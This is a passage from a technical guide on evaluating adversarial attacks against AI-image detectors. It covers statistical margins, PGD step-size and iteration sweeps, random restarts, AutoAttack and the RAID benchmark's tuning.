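For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 images, 7 with 200, 3 with 1,000 and 1 with 10,000, the number of fakes that Carlini and Farid attacked. For a per-image success rate, the sample size is the number of images that the detector classified correctly before the attack, which can be much smaller than the test set.

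HIVE's accuracy on high-resolution fakes rose from 72% to 82% at the larger budget, but rate limits restricted the test to 100 images from that dataset, about 50 of each class. The rise was therefore only five images, from 36 of 50 to 41 of 50. By Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, the 95% intervals are 58% to 83% and 69% to 90%. Strong noise may resemble a synthetic trait, as Mavali and colleagues suggested, but the rise could easily be due to chance.

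The simple formula fails when an attack works on every image or none, because it gives a margin of error of zero. A common rule for these cases is that if an event never happens in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. An attack that fails on all 50 test images might still work on up to 6% of images in a larger test.

AUROC needs a different formula. If a detector is truly at chance, with equal score distributions for the two classes, the standard error with n real images and m fakes is

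√((n + m + 1) / (12nm))

With 100 images of each class, a result of 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. The margin falls to 0.02 with 1,000 real images and 4,000 fakes, as in the main tests by Eddoubi and colleagues. Demchenko and colleagues had only 100 real images, so a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate would depend on just five of them.

Bootstrapping works for all of these measures. The tester draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, allowing repeats, recalculates the measure, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Budhkar and colleagues used 2,000 draws, which gave these intervals:

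| Measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.993 to 1.000 | 0.914 to 0.961 |
| Accuracy | 98.3% to 100% | 78.3% to 85.8% |
| Fakes that passed as real | 0% to 2.6% | 28.9% to 42.2% |

The attack clearly had an effect, since none of the intervals overlap. But the share of fakes that escaped detection could plausibly be from under 30% to over 40%.

Each draw should keep the clean and attacked versions of an image together, so that the interval for the difference reflects the attack and not the choice of images. It should also keep related images together. RAID has four fakes for each real image, all made from the same caption, and treating them as unrelated could make the interval too narrow. None of these intervals covers the randomness of the attack itself, which the tester has to measure by repeating the attack.

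Readers can also catch reporting errors with arithmetic. On a balanced test set, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on real and AI-generated images. In another of their comparisons, Budhkar and colleagues report that 78% of attacked AI-generated images passed as real and that accuracy was 88.5%. Even if the detector classified every real image correctly, its accuracy on a balanced set couldn't exceed 61%. Either one figure is wrong or the set wasn't balanced.

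### The minimum to report

A reader can judge most claims about an attack's success from the following figures:

- the number of real and AI-generated images in the test, and which of them the attacker altered
- the threshold, and the clean images on which the tester chose it
- accuracy on real and AI-generated images separately, before and after the attack
- the per-image success rate for each class, as a count as well as a percentage ("41 of 50")
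- the clean and attacked AUROC, with the relative drop as an optional addition
- the share of fakes caught at a stated false-positive rate, before and after the attack, and the false-positive rate on attacked real images at the same threshold
- a 95% confidence interval for each main result
- any extra condition for success, such as an LPIPS limit, and the number of images that the detector declined to classify

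If the test covers several generators or datasets, each needs its own set of figures.

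## How step size, iterations and starting points change the result

An attack searches for a change to an image, within a set budget, that fools the detector. If it finds one, the detector can be fooled on that image, and anyone can verify this by checking the score and the size of the change. If it finds none, a better search might still have succeeded. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) compares this to testing software, where a run that finds no bugs doesn't prove that the program has none.

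An attack that fools a detector on 30% of images therefore shows that at least 30% are vulnerable. In terms of accuracy:

true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) warn in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the gap between a model's measured accuracy under attack and its true worst-case accuracy can be arbitrarily large. Badly chosen settings widen this gap, always by making the detector look more robust than it is. Trying many settings and keeping the most damaging result is therefore not cherry-picking. It can't make a detector look weaker than it is, provided that the altered images stay within the perturbation budget and the detector gives an image the same score every time.

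Occasionally a mathematical proof sets a minimum for a network's robust accuracy, which limits how far the measured value can be above the true one. Croce and Hein tested a network for recognising handwritten digits whose robust accuracy was provably at least 93.32%. The original paper had reported 96.38% under attack, and Croce and Hein's attacks lowered this to 93.96%, so the true value is between 93.32% and 93.96%. Such proofs are rarely practical for large networks, and without one a tester can't tell how far the measured value is from the true one.

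### Steps that are too small or too large

A step size can be too small for the attack to use its full budget. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.10, while a budget of 32/255 allows about 0.125. A tester who ran this attack from the unaltered image would report a budget of 32/255 but test changes of at most 25.5/255. Many values would change by even less because the gradient would reverse direction between some steps. After a random start, crossing the whole permitted range would take about 25 steps of this size.

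A step about as large as the budget causes the opposite problem, because the attack can jump over the changes that would have worked. Suppose an attacker can change only one pixel value, by at most 8/255 (0.0314), and only changes from 0.010 to 0.015 fool the detector. The loss peaks in the middle of that range, at 0.0125, and falls steadily on both sides, so the gradient always points towards the range. The table shows ten PGD steps starting from a change of zero.

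| Step size | Changes the attack tries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0005, 0.0010, … 0.0050 | Stops short of the window |
| 0.002 | 0.002, 0.004, … 0.010, 0.012, 0.014, 0.012, … | Inside from the fifth step onwards |
| 0.01 | 0.010, 0.020, 0.010, 0.020, … | Inside after every odd step |
| 0.05 | 0.0314, −0.0186, 0.0314, −0.0186, … | Never inside |

With steps of 0.05, the first step overshoots and the projection brings the change back to 0.0314. The gradient now points down, so the next step moves the change to −0.0186, and the one after that returns it to 0.0314. The attack keeps alternating between these two values, so more iterations wouldn't help.

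With a step size of 0.01, the attack enters the window on the first step and leaves it on the second. After ten steps the change is 0.020, so a program that returns only the last image would report a failure even though the attack succeeded at five earlier steps. Saving the best image from the whole run avoids this. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack software, that many existing programs don't save it.

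In a real image, the attack changes nearly 200,000 values at once, and the changes that fool a detector don't fall within a single range. But large steps still restrict the search. At a step size of 2ε, every value with a non-zero slope jumps to an edge of its permitted range, wherever it was before. The attack then tries almost only images in which every value has changed by the full budget. The best attack on a linear detector is one of those images, but this may not be true for other detectors. At a budget of 8/255, Eddoubi and colleagues found steps of 0.05 much less effective than steps of 0.01.

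No single ratio of step size to perturbation budget works best on every network. Croce and Hein ran PGD with three step sizes on 43 object and digit classifiers, using 100 iterations and five restarts each time. The table shows the robust accuracy of three of these classifiers, named after the researchers who developed them. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Classifier | Step of ε/10 | Step of ε/4 | Step of 2ε |
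|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 7.3% | 6.0% | 17.2% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% |

The common step size, a quarter of the budget, is the best of the three for the first two classifiers, but it makes the last one look about three times as robust as the largest step does. Croce and Hein think defences like this one distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely doesn't help, and that very large steps then do better because they amount to an "informed random search".

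### What more iterations add

Extra iterations let an attack with small steps use its whole budget and recover from moves that set it back. In a white-box attack, they can't make the result worse if the program saves the best image, since a 100-iteration run includes every image from a 20-iteration run with the same settings and starting point. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses this to check its evaluation, on the basis that 100 iterations of PGD should lower robust accuracy more than 20 do.

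Adding iterations eventually stops helping. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss tended to level off below the value that APGD, which adjusts its own step size, reached on the same networks. An attack run for 1,000 iterations may therefore be weaker than one run for 100.

Testers also cut iterations to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduces a standard attack from 100 iterations to 40 and runs it on a quarter of the test images. The paper reasonably argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early, but it acknowledges that the shorter attack misses some borderline images. Its reported robust accuracy is therefore probably a little too high.

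More iterations can make a transfer attack less effective. PGD raises the surrogates' loss, and the tester hopes that the target detector's loss will rise with it. Early steps can exploit weaknesses that many detectors share, but later steps may exploit quirks of the surrogates alone, or undo changes that were fooling the target. This is overfitting, as when a network memorises its training data. Saving the best image doesn't help, because the program can only choose that image by the surrogates' loss. Eddoubi and colleagues stopped at ten iterations for this reason.

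### Random starts and restarts

The one-pixel example also shows how a random start can help an attack. With the conventional step of 2/255, or 0.0078, an attack that starts from zero alternates between 0.0078 and 0.0157, one below the window and the other above it. A random start shifts both values but keeps them 0.0078 apart. The window is 0.005 wide, so about 64% of random starts put one of the values inside it.

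A restart gives the attack another chance. If one run succeeds on an image with probability q, and the runs are independent, then the probability that at least one of R runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^R

If each run has a 64% chance of success, at least one of five runs succeeds more than 99% of the time. With steps of 0.05, an attack succeeds only if its random start already lies in the window, which happens 8% of the time. Five runs raise the chance of success to 34%, so restarts can make up for a poor step size only slowly.

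Some images need far more than five runs. Mosbach and colleagues attacked individual images 10,000 times each from random starting points and plotted the loss that each run reached. For some images, only a few starting points led to success. If one run in 1,000 works, ten runs have about a 1% chance of finding an adversarial image, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs.

A tester who restarts an attack from several points should take the worst result for each image, as when running several different attacks. The starting points also have to differ. The main attack in RAID starts from the unaltered image, and if the detector involves no randomness, restarting an attack that does the same will give the same result every time.

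*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) calls PGD with random restarts the standard reference attack for ℓ∞ robustness. But restarts can weaken an attack when computing time is limited. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image and measured how close it came to the best result from all the attacks combined. In one test on small photographs, using a norm that adds up the changes to all values, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% and the version in a popular software library scored 26%. They found that the library version ran five random starts by default, while the original ran one, so the library version used up its passes before trying smaller perturbation budgets.

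### The collapse of logit pairing

Researchers in image classification learned how much these settings matter from a defence called logit pairing. The method, introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), trains a network to produce similar logits for an image and its attacked version. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it appeared to work much better than the usual method of training on attacked images. Under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 27.9% with logit pairing and 1.5% with the usual method.

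A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reran the attack with the defenders' evaluation code. Increasing the number of iterations from the default of 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it stopped making progress, for at most 1,000 iterations. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network output the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of images. An attack that counted any wrong label as a success reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

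Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier and lower close to the original. PGD needed more steps to get through this region, but it got through, so the defence had mostly slowed the attack. Kannan and colleagues told them that the published 27.9% came from other, unreleased networks. The collapse was therefore shown only for the released network, although it uses the same method.

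Mosbach and colleagues examined the released version for smaller photographs, along with two cheaper relatives of the method that need no attacked images during training. They first searched a grid of step sizes and iteration counts and then added restarts. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 76.5 grey levels, they measured these robust accuracies on 1,000 images:

| Network | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts |
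|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Trained on PGD images | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The default attack in the first column had a step-to-budget ratio of 0.03. Its reach was a third more than the budget, so it could use the whole budget but had little room to reverse direction. The stronger attack had a ratio of 0.65, far above the conventional 0.25, so a tester following the convention would have had no reason to try it.

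The result for the undefended network is just as relevant to detectors. Even the weak default attack reduced its accuracy to zero, so poor settings did not make it look robust. Most published detectors also have no defence against gradient attacks, and white-box PGD usually defeats them at ordinary settings. The choice of settings is much more likely to change the conclusion for a hardened detector or in a transfer test, where the attack is harder.

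The network trained on PGD images, by contrast, lost only about seven percentage points of accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with more than 65 for logit squeezing. The default attack had still overstated its robustness, and an even stronger attack could lower the figure again. Computation also limits how thorough these tests can be. Running 10,000 restarts of 200 iterations on 1,000 images takes up to two billion gradient calculations, which is feasible for a small digit classifier but not for a detector built on CLIP.

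Mosbach and colleagues' attack cut the accuracy of the released logit-pairing network from 31.8% to 3.6%. On handwritten digits, however, adding adversarial logit pairing to training on PGD images raised accuracy against the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9%. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether this small gain was real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss.

### AutoAttack and the defences it overturned

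A grid search with thousands of restarts depends on the patience of the person running it, and developers have little incentive to be patient when attacking their own defence. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to remove that dependence. It runs a fixed set of four attacks and counts an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with cross-entropy loss
- APGD with the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn
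- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the verdict
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes, up to 5,000 per image

The three gradient attacks get 100 iterations per run, and all other settings stay the same for every classifier.

When retested with AutoAttack, all but one of the 49 published classifiers without random components had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. Eight lost more than 30 percentage points, and one digit classifier fell from 64.25% to zero. The exception scored 0.03 points above its published figure. Its developers had tested it with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack.

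The retest also changed which defences looked best. A network by Wang and Zhang had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47.0% for an older network by Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, Wang and Zhang's network fell to 26.9% and the older one to 44.0%.

Automatic step sizes explain only part of this. APGD alone gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 21 of the 49 classifiers with cross-entropy loss, and for 45 with the DLR loss. Two-class detectors can't use the DLR loss, so AutoAttack's record on object classifiers doesn't guarantee that an adapted version will be as reliable on detectors.

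Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. It has since become the standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

### Letting software choose the attack

Fixed settings save work and make results comparable, but they can't suit every network. Newer tools therefore search for the best attack on each network. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses software to choose how to combine AutoAttack's components.

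Mura and colleagues automate the choice of loss, step-size schedule and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps). Their attack looks for the smallest change that fools the network. For each combination, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It attacks a set of validation images with a few random settings and records the median size of the successful changes.
2. It fits a statistical model that predicts this median for settings it hasn't tried, with a measure of uncertainty.
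3. It tries the settings that look most promising, updates the model and repeats.
4. It keeps the settings with the smallest median.

On 12 robust classifiers, this search found smaller successful changes than competing attacks did. The best settings differ between networks, so the tester has to repeat the search for each new one. But a single final run then shows how robust accuracy declines as the budget grows, while PGD needs a separate run for each budget.

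AttackBench supports the case against fixed step sizes, though not overwhelmingly. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks in 815 experiments, and no attack that ranked first used a fixed step size. But ordinary PGD, which does use one, made the top five for ℓ∞ attacks on small photographs. The software sometimes mattered more than the algorithm. On ImageNet, one library's version of APGD scored 97% on the benchmark's measure for ℓ∞ attacks, while the original code scored 39.1%. The two used different losses by default. A report should therefore name the library and its version as well as the attack.

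*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that even automatic attacks like AutoAttack overestimate the robustness of advanced defences, such as those that combine several networks. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents an attack for defences that add a dummy class to a classifier. Searching over step sizes will not find such an attack if the loss is wrong for the defence, so an unusual detector may need an attack written for it.

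Language models may take over some of that work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a paper describing a defence, along with its code, and asked them to write a program that breaks the defence. One agent succeeded on 75% of 24 defences from a self-study course with deliberately simple code, but on only 13% of 51 implementations of published defences. The best result on the published defences was 21%. AI agents have become much better at programming since those March 2025 results, so the rates are probably higher now.

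## Running a sweep of attack settings and reading it

A sweep runs the same attack over a grid of settings to find the strongest one. In the 2026 revision of RAID, Eddoubi and colleagues ran a sweep on seven image detectors to choose the step size and number of iterations for the whole benchmark. The best step size changed with the budget, whereas the benchmark's first version had used one step size throughout.

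### The sweep in RAID

Eddoubi and colleagues used 1,000 images, 200 real and 200 from each of four generators. They tested each detector on PGD attacks computed on the other six and measured the relative drop in its AUROC. They combined step sizes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 with 10, 20 and 30 iterations and ran each combination from three random starting points, for a total of 27 configurations per budget.

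The table shows the relative AUROC drop after ten iterations, averaged over the seven detectors and three starting points. A larger drop means a stronger attack.

| Step size α | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 | Budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.8% | 69.8% | – |
| 0.03 | 57.6% | 78.7% | 86.8% |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 73.2% | 87.5% |

(At 32/255, the published comparison is between the two larger steps.)

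The smallest step size is best at a budget of 8/255, the middle one is best at 16/255, and the two larger ones nearly tie for best at 32/255. The worst choice is a step size of 0.05 at 8/255, where one step exceeds the whole budget and overshoots. This makes the attack 24.7 percentage points less effective.

A poor step size can also distort comparisons between budgets. With α fixed at 0.05, raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 increases the drop from 40.1% to 87.5%. With the best step size at each budget, the drop increases from 64.8% to 87.5%. A tester who used only α = 0.05 would therefore think small-budget attacks were much weaker than they are.

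Tripling the number of iterations changed the result by at most 4.6 points at the step sizes that Eddoubi and colleagues selected. They judged this too small a change to justify three times the computation and used ten iterations at every budget. That is sensible for a benchmark, but 4.6 points is not much less than the 5.5-point difference between step sizes of 0.03 and 0.05 at a budget of 16/255. Someone testing a single detector usually has enough compute to run the extra iterations.

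Differences of this size are worth interpreting only if they exceed the variation caused by the attack's random starts. At 16/255, with the selected settings, the standard deviation over three random starts was at most 1.4 points for any detector. Random starts are therefore unlikely to explain a 5.5-point gap in the average, but they could easily explain the 0.7-point gap between the two larger steps at 32/255. Eddoubi and colleagues kept a step of 0.03 at 32/255, although 0.05 scored slightly higher.

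### Step size as a share of the budget

The best step sizes look less erratic when each is divided by its budget. The next table sorts the same eight results by this ratio and shows how far each falls below the best result at its budget.

| α/ε | Budget | α | Points below the best at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 16/255 | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| 0.24 | 32/255 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| 0.32 | 8/255 | 0.01 | 0 |
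| 0.40 | 32/255 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 16/255 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 16/255 | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| 0.96 | 8/255 | 0.03 | 7.2 |
| 1.59 | 8/255 | 0.05 | 24.7 |

Eddoubi and colleagues chose settings with ratios of step size to budget between about 0.24 and 0.48, and the attack gets weaker on both sides of that range. A step of 0.03 is nearly as large as the budget at 8/255, about half the budget at 16/255 and a quarter of it at 32/255, so the same step size produces three quite different attacks. This is a reason to sweep the ratio instead of the raw step size.

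The evidence for the range is thin because it rests on three values of α. At 8/255 the best step was the smallest one tested, so an even smaller step might have done better. The highest figure at 32/255 came from the largest step, so a larger one might have improved on it. Only at 16/255 did the best value have a worse one on each side, and the grid there had no values between 0.16 and 0.48.

Ten iterations may also have been too few for the small steps. At a ratio of 0.16, crossing the permitted range takes about 13 steps, so some pixel values couldn't get across in ten. The 8.9-point deficit could mean that the step was too small for any attack, or only for a ten-step one.

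An older sweep suggests that the best step size depends on the number of iterations. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared step sizes from ε down to ε/75 on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, with 150 iterations and the best of ten random starts. Under an ℓ∞ limit, ε/10 worked best on average. That is well below the range in RAID, but 150 steps of ε/10 can cross the permitted range seven times, while ten such steps can cross only half of it. The networks were also different, and the attack used the target networks' own gradients, so the iteration count may not explain the whole difference. Still, the best ratio with ten iterations may not be the best with 100.

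The best ratio of step size to budget can even change between datasets for the same defence. After their grid search, Mosbach and colleagues used steps of 0.65 times the budget on handwritten digits, but 0.25 times the budget on small colour photographs. On the photographs, the accuracy of a network trained with logit squeezing fell from 27.0% under the default attack to 7.0% with 400 iterations at that ratio, and to 1.7% with 100 restarts.

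### Comparing the attack with random noise

As a control, Eddoubi and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the images, with a standard deviation of ε and every change clipped to the budget. The noise lowered AUROC by 9.8% to 15.9% in relative terms, while the selected attacks lowered it by 64.8% to 86.8%. Most of the drop under attack therefore comes from the direction of the changes.

The control changes the image a little less than the attack does. After clipping, about a third of the noise values are at the edge of the budget, and the root-mean-square change is about 0.72ε. An attack with large enough steps can move most pixel values by the full ε. A stricter control would move every value by ε, with the sign chosen at random. It would probably do more damage than the clipped noise, but it seems unlikely to close a gap of more than 50 points.

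However, doing more damage than noise doesn't show that an attack is well tuned. Even the weakest setting in the sweep, with a drop of 40.1%, did far more damage than noise. A tester who compared only that setting with the control would correctly conclude that the attack worked, but might not notice that a better setting would have increased the drop by almost 25 points.

### The starting point as another setting

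The main results in RAID are stronger than the sweep's, although Eddoubi and colleagues used the same step sizes and number of iterations:

| Budget | Sweep, random starts, 1,000 images | Main test, start from zero, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 64.8% | 70.6% |
| 16/255 | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| 32/255 | 86.8% | 88.7% |

The columns differ in both the images and the starting point, so differences in the results can't be attributed to either one alone. But the pattern at 16/255 suggests that random starts may weaken this attack. Six of the seven detectors had a smaller drop with random starts. The gap was largest for Wang's detector, which dropped 66.2% with random starts and 73.5% without them. LaDeDa was the exception, dropping 56.1% with random starts and 54.7% without them.

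Eddoubi and colleagues conclude from the small spread between random starts that their results don't depend on the random start. That follows for one random start compared with another, but testing whether random starts as a group are weaker than starting from the unaltered image would require running both on the same 1,000 images.

A random start may weaken a ten-step attack because the attack has to use some of its steps to undo the initial noise. In white-box tests by Diao and colleagues, however, PGD with a random start was much stronger than the equivalent attack without one. A sweep should therefore include both kinds of start.

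### The first version of RAID and the revision

The first version of RAID, from June 2025, used a step size of 0.05 at every budget. It credited the ConvNeXt version of DRCT with "inherent robustness" because the detector still had an F1 score of 0.29 at 16/255. F1 combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of flagged images that are fake, and a perfect score is 1. In the revision, Eddoubi and colleagues attack the same detector with its own gradients, and its AUROC at 16/255 is 0.03. This means that in nearly every pair of one real and one fake image, it rates the real one as more likely to be fake.

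The step size may not explain the whole reversal, because the revision also changed the formulation of the attack and the measure of success. The sweep does confirm that a step of 0.05, which is 0.80 of the budget at 16/255, is too large.

The change of measure could account for a lot of it. Suppose an attacked test set has 100 real images and 400 fakes, the same proportions as RAID. Every real image now scores 0.9, 85 of the fakes score 0.6, and the other 315 score 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches 85 fakes, misses 315 and wrongly flags all 100 real images. Its F1 is

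2 × 85 / (2 × 85 + 100 + 315) ≈ 0.29

The detector's AUROC is exactly 0, because every real image scores above every fake. These scores are invented, but they show that an F1 of 0.29 was not good evidence of robustness. Eddoubi and colleagues now use F1 only on clean images.

The sweep also gives a rough idea of how much the step size might have contributed. In the transfer tests at 16/255, attacks with a step of 0.05 were 5.5 points weaker than those with a step of 0.03. The gap could be larger for a single detector under a white-box attack, since the sweep averages over seven detectors and never uses the target's gradients. Running the revised white-box attack on DRCT with both step sizes would isolate the effect of step size.

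The revised white-box attack may still not be as strong as possible, because it uses settings chosen for transfer. RINE's AUROC under white-box attack was 0.03 at 8/255, 0.05 at 16/255 and 0.07 at 32/255, whereas under a perfect attack it would never rise as the budget grew. The differences hardly matter for RINE, which fails badly at all three budgets. On a hardened detector, a similar weakness in the attack could change the conclusion, so a tester should sweep the settings again for the white-box attack.

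### Changing only the number of iterations

Mavali and colleagues ran a narrower check of their attack, comparing 5, 10 and 20 iterations with the budget fixed at 8/255 and the step size at 2/255. They computed the attack on one detector at a time and averaged the AUROC of the other three.

| Attack computed on | 5 iterations | 10 iterations | 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi | 0.834 | 0.843 | 0.837 |
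| DRCT, CLIP version | 0.498 | 0.491 | 0.485 |
| DRCT, ConvNeXt version | 0.912 | 0.916 | 0.918 |
| UnivFD | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.808 |

The average hardly changes, which is why they considered ten iterations enough. But for attacks computed on the CLIP version of DRCT, the only ones that did much damage here, the AUROC fell by 1.3 points and was still falling at 20 iterations.

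The flat average is less informative than it looks. Five steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by 10/255, more than the budget allows, so all three runs were long enough to use the full budget. The attacks computed on UnivFD hardly affected the other detectors, and an attack that doesn't transfer can easily remain ineffective after ten more steps.

The step test may also have measured a weaker attack than the one in the main results. Ten iterations of PGD gave an average AUROC of 0.810 in the step test and 0.586 in the main results, though both used images from the same dataset and the same stated settings. For attacks computed on UnivFD, the figures were 0.992 and 0.599. The two tests may have used different subsets of the images, but the gap is so wide that it is risky to apply the step test's findings to the main attack.

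The larger problem is that Mavali and colleagues tried only one step size. If the step is too large, extra iterations may just repeat the same overshoot. A tester who sees a flat line as K changes can't tell from it what would happen with another α, loss or starting point.

Transfer attacks don't typically produce a flat line either. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) computed attacks on one object classifier and tested them on others, using a budget of 16/255. I-FGSM succeeded on 36.1% of images at the usual ten iterations and 51.6% at its best setting. It transferred worse with more iterations, and a single large step worked better than ten small ones. VMI-FGSM, a variant that aims to stabilise the attack's direction, kept improving with more iterations and rose from 69.5% at the default setting to 73.8% at its best.

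Tuning also helped against a system whose internals the researchers couldn't see. Zhang and colleagues attacked Google's commercial image-recognition service with 100 images and five attack methods. Adjusting the settings raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 35.2%, before they added any of their new techniques. The size of the improvement is uncertain because they used only 100 images.

*SoK* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, calls the usual ten iterations arbitrary. In its tests, most targeted attacks improved when run for 100 iterations instead of the usual 40, and it recommends continuing until the success rate levels off. That advice suits attacks that keep improving, but not ones like I-FGSM, which may peak early. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) likewise found that a momentum attack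 transferred best at an intermediate step.

A tester who sees the target's scores can find that peak afterwards, but a real attacker often can't because, as *SoK* points out, the best stopping point isn't known in advance. Picking the best K separately for each image therefore uses information that a transfer attacker wouldn't normally have. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* instead uses leave-one-out validation, choosing the stopping step for each image from the results on all the others.

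### A sweep for one detector

The following procedure is for a white-box test. The numbers are starting points for an ordinary detector and may need to change.

1. Set aside a few hundred images for tuning, with both real images and fakes from every generator in the test. Keep them out of the final results.
2. Choose step-to-budget ratios that double each time, such as 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 2. At a budget of 8/255, these are steps of 0.5/255 to 16/255.
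3. Run each ratio for 100 iterations, once from the unaltered image and once from a random start. Save the image with the highest loss so far after 10, 20, 50 and 100 iterations.
4. If the best ratio is at either end of the grid, extend the grid. If the results are still moving at 100 iterations, double the number.
5. Take the best two or three ratios and add random restarts until further ones stop finding new errors or the computing budget runs out.
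6. Fix the settings, run them on the images kept for the final test, and report both the best single setting and the worst case for each image.

The best ratio may change with the budget, so each budget needs its own sweep. At a ratio of 1/16, an attack needs 32 steps to cross the permitted range, so a poor result after ten steps is not a reason to discard that ratio.

"Still moving" needs a definition before the test. It could reasonably mean that doubling K changes the per-image success rate by one percentage point or more at any promising ratio. With 200 tuning images, one point is only two images, so it's also worth checking whether the mean loss has levelled off.

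The order of the steps follows *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), which suggests choosing the loss, step size and optimiser with one restart, then using the remaining computation for more restarts. The paper also recommends shrinking the step size during the run, usually dividing it by ten halfway through and again at three quarters as a starting point. This lets an attack make large moves first and small corrections later, so a tester could add such a schedule to the grid.

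Recent papers often run a much smaller version of this sweep. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, with ten iterations and five restarts of each. It adds a one-step attack and keeps the most damaging of the 11 results for each image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses a single step size of ε/4 with 20 iterations and three restarts, also keeping the worst result for each image. Both are better than one run at default settings. But ten steps of ε/10 can only just reach the edge of the budget from the original image, and neither grid includes the large steps that worked best on some classifiers in Croce and Hein's tests.

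*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* also ranked 20 image encoders using one restart and using five. The two rankings correlated at more than 0.97, which supports using few restarts for a rough comparison. One restart may still overestimate robustness, since extra restarts could lower every encoder's accuracy without changing the ranking.

### Keeping the tuning images separate

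The best setting on a small set of images tends to look better than it is. Suppose nine settings all have a true success rate of 50%, and a tester tries each one on a different 100 images. The highest of the nine measured rates will be about 57% on average, by chance alone. Testing every setting on the same images reduces this bias, because easy images then help all of them, but doesn't eliminate it.

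Eddoubi and colleagues tuned their attack on 1,000 images from the same test set they used for the main results. This probably made little difference, since they tuned only two numbers and the gaps between most settings were large. They also chose the settings using average results on the seven detectors they held out in turn, so each target influenced the settings used to attack it. An attacker without access to the target couldn't do this. For a stricter transfer test, the tester can choose the settings using only the surrogates, holding out one at a time, and attack the real target only at the end.

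The separation matters when estimating how well a setting would work on new images. An individual success in a white-box test counts without it, no matter how many settings the tester tried, so the final report should include the worst case for each image as well as the best single setting.

### Best single setting and worst case

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 test images correctly before the attack. One setting fools it on 600 of them, another on 550 and another on 300, and at least one of the three fools it on 750. The best single setting has a success rate of 60%, but the detector is vulnerable on at least 75% of the images.

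A gap like this means that different images need different settings. It also suggests that the search may be incomplete, since another ratio or more restarts might find further errors. If the best setting had fooled the detector on 740 of the 750 images, the other two would have added little, and the tester could trust the number more. Even then, all three settings might share a weakness.

In a transfer test, the figure for the best single setting applies to an attacker who must choose one setting in advance. The worst-case figure applies to an attacker who can make a version of the image with every setting and find out which of them passes, for example by uploading them all to a service that shows its verdict. Reporting only the worst case would exaggerate what an attacker with one attempt can do.

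Taking the worst of many results also raises the success rate of random noise. If a tester takes the worst result from 20 attacked versions of each image, a fair control is the worst result from 20 noisy versions. Matching the number of versions matters most for images that scored close to the threshold before the attack.

### The cost of a sweep

The 27 configurations in RAID's sweep add up to 540 iterations per image for each detector under test. Every iteration needs six gradients, one per surrogate. Repeating the sweep with each of the seven detectors left out in turn requires 22,680 gradient calculations per image at each budget, or nearly 23 million for 1,000 images.

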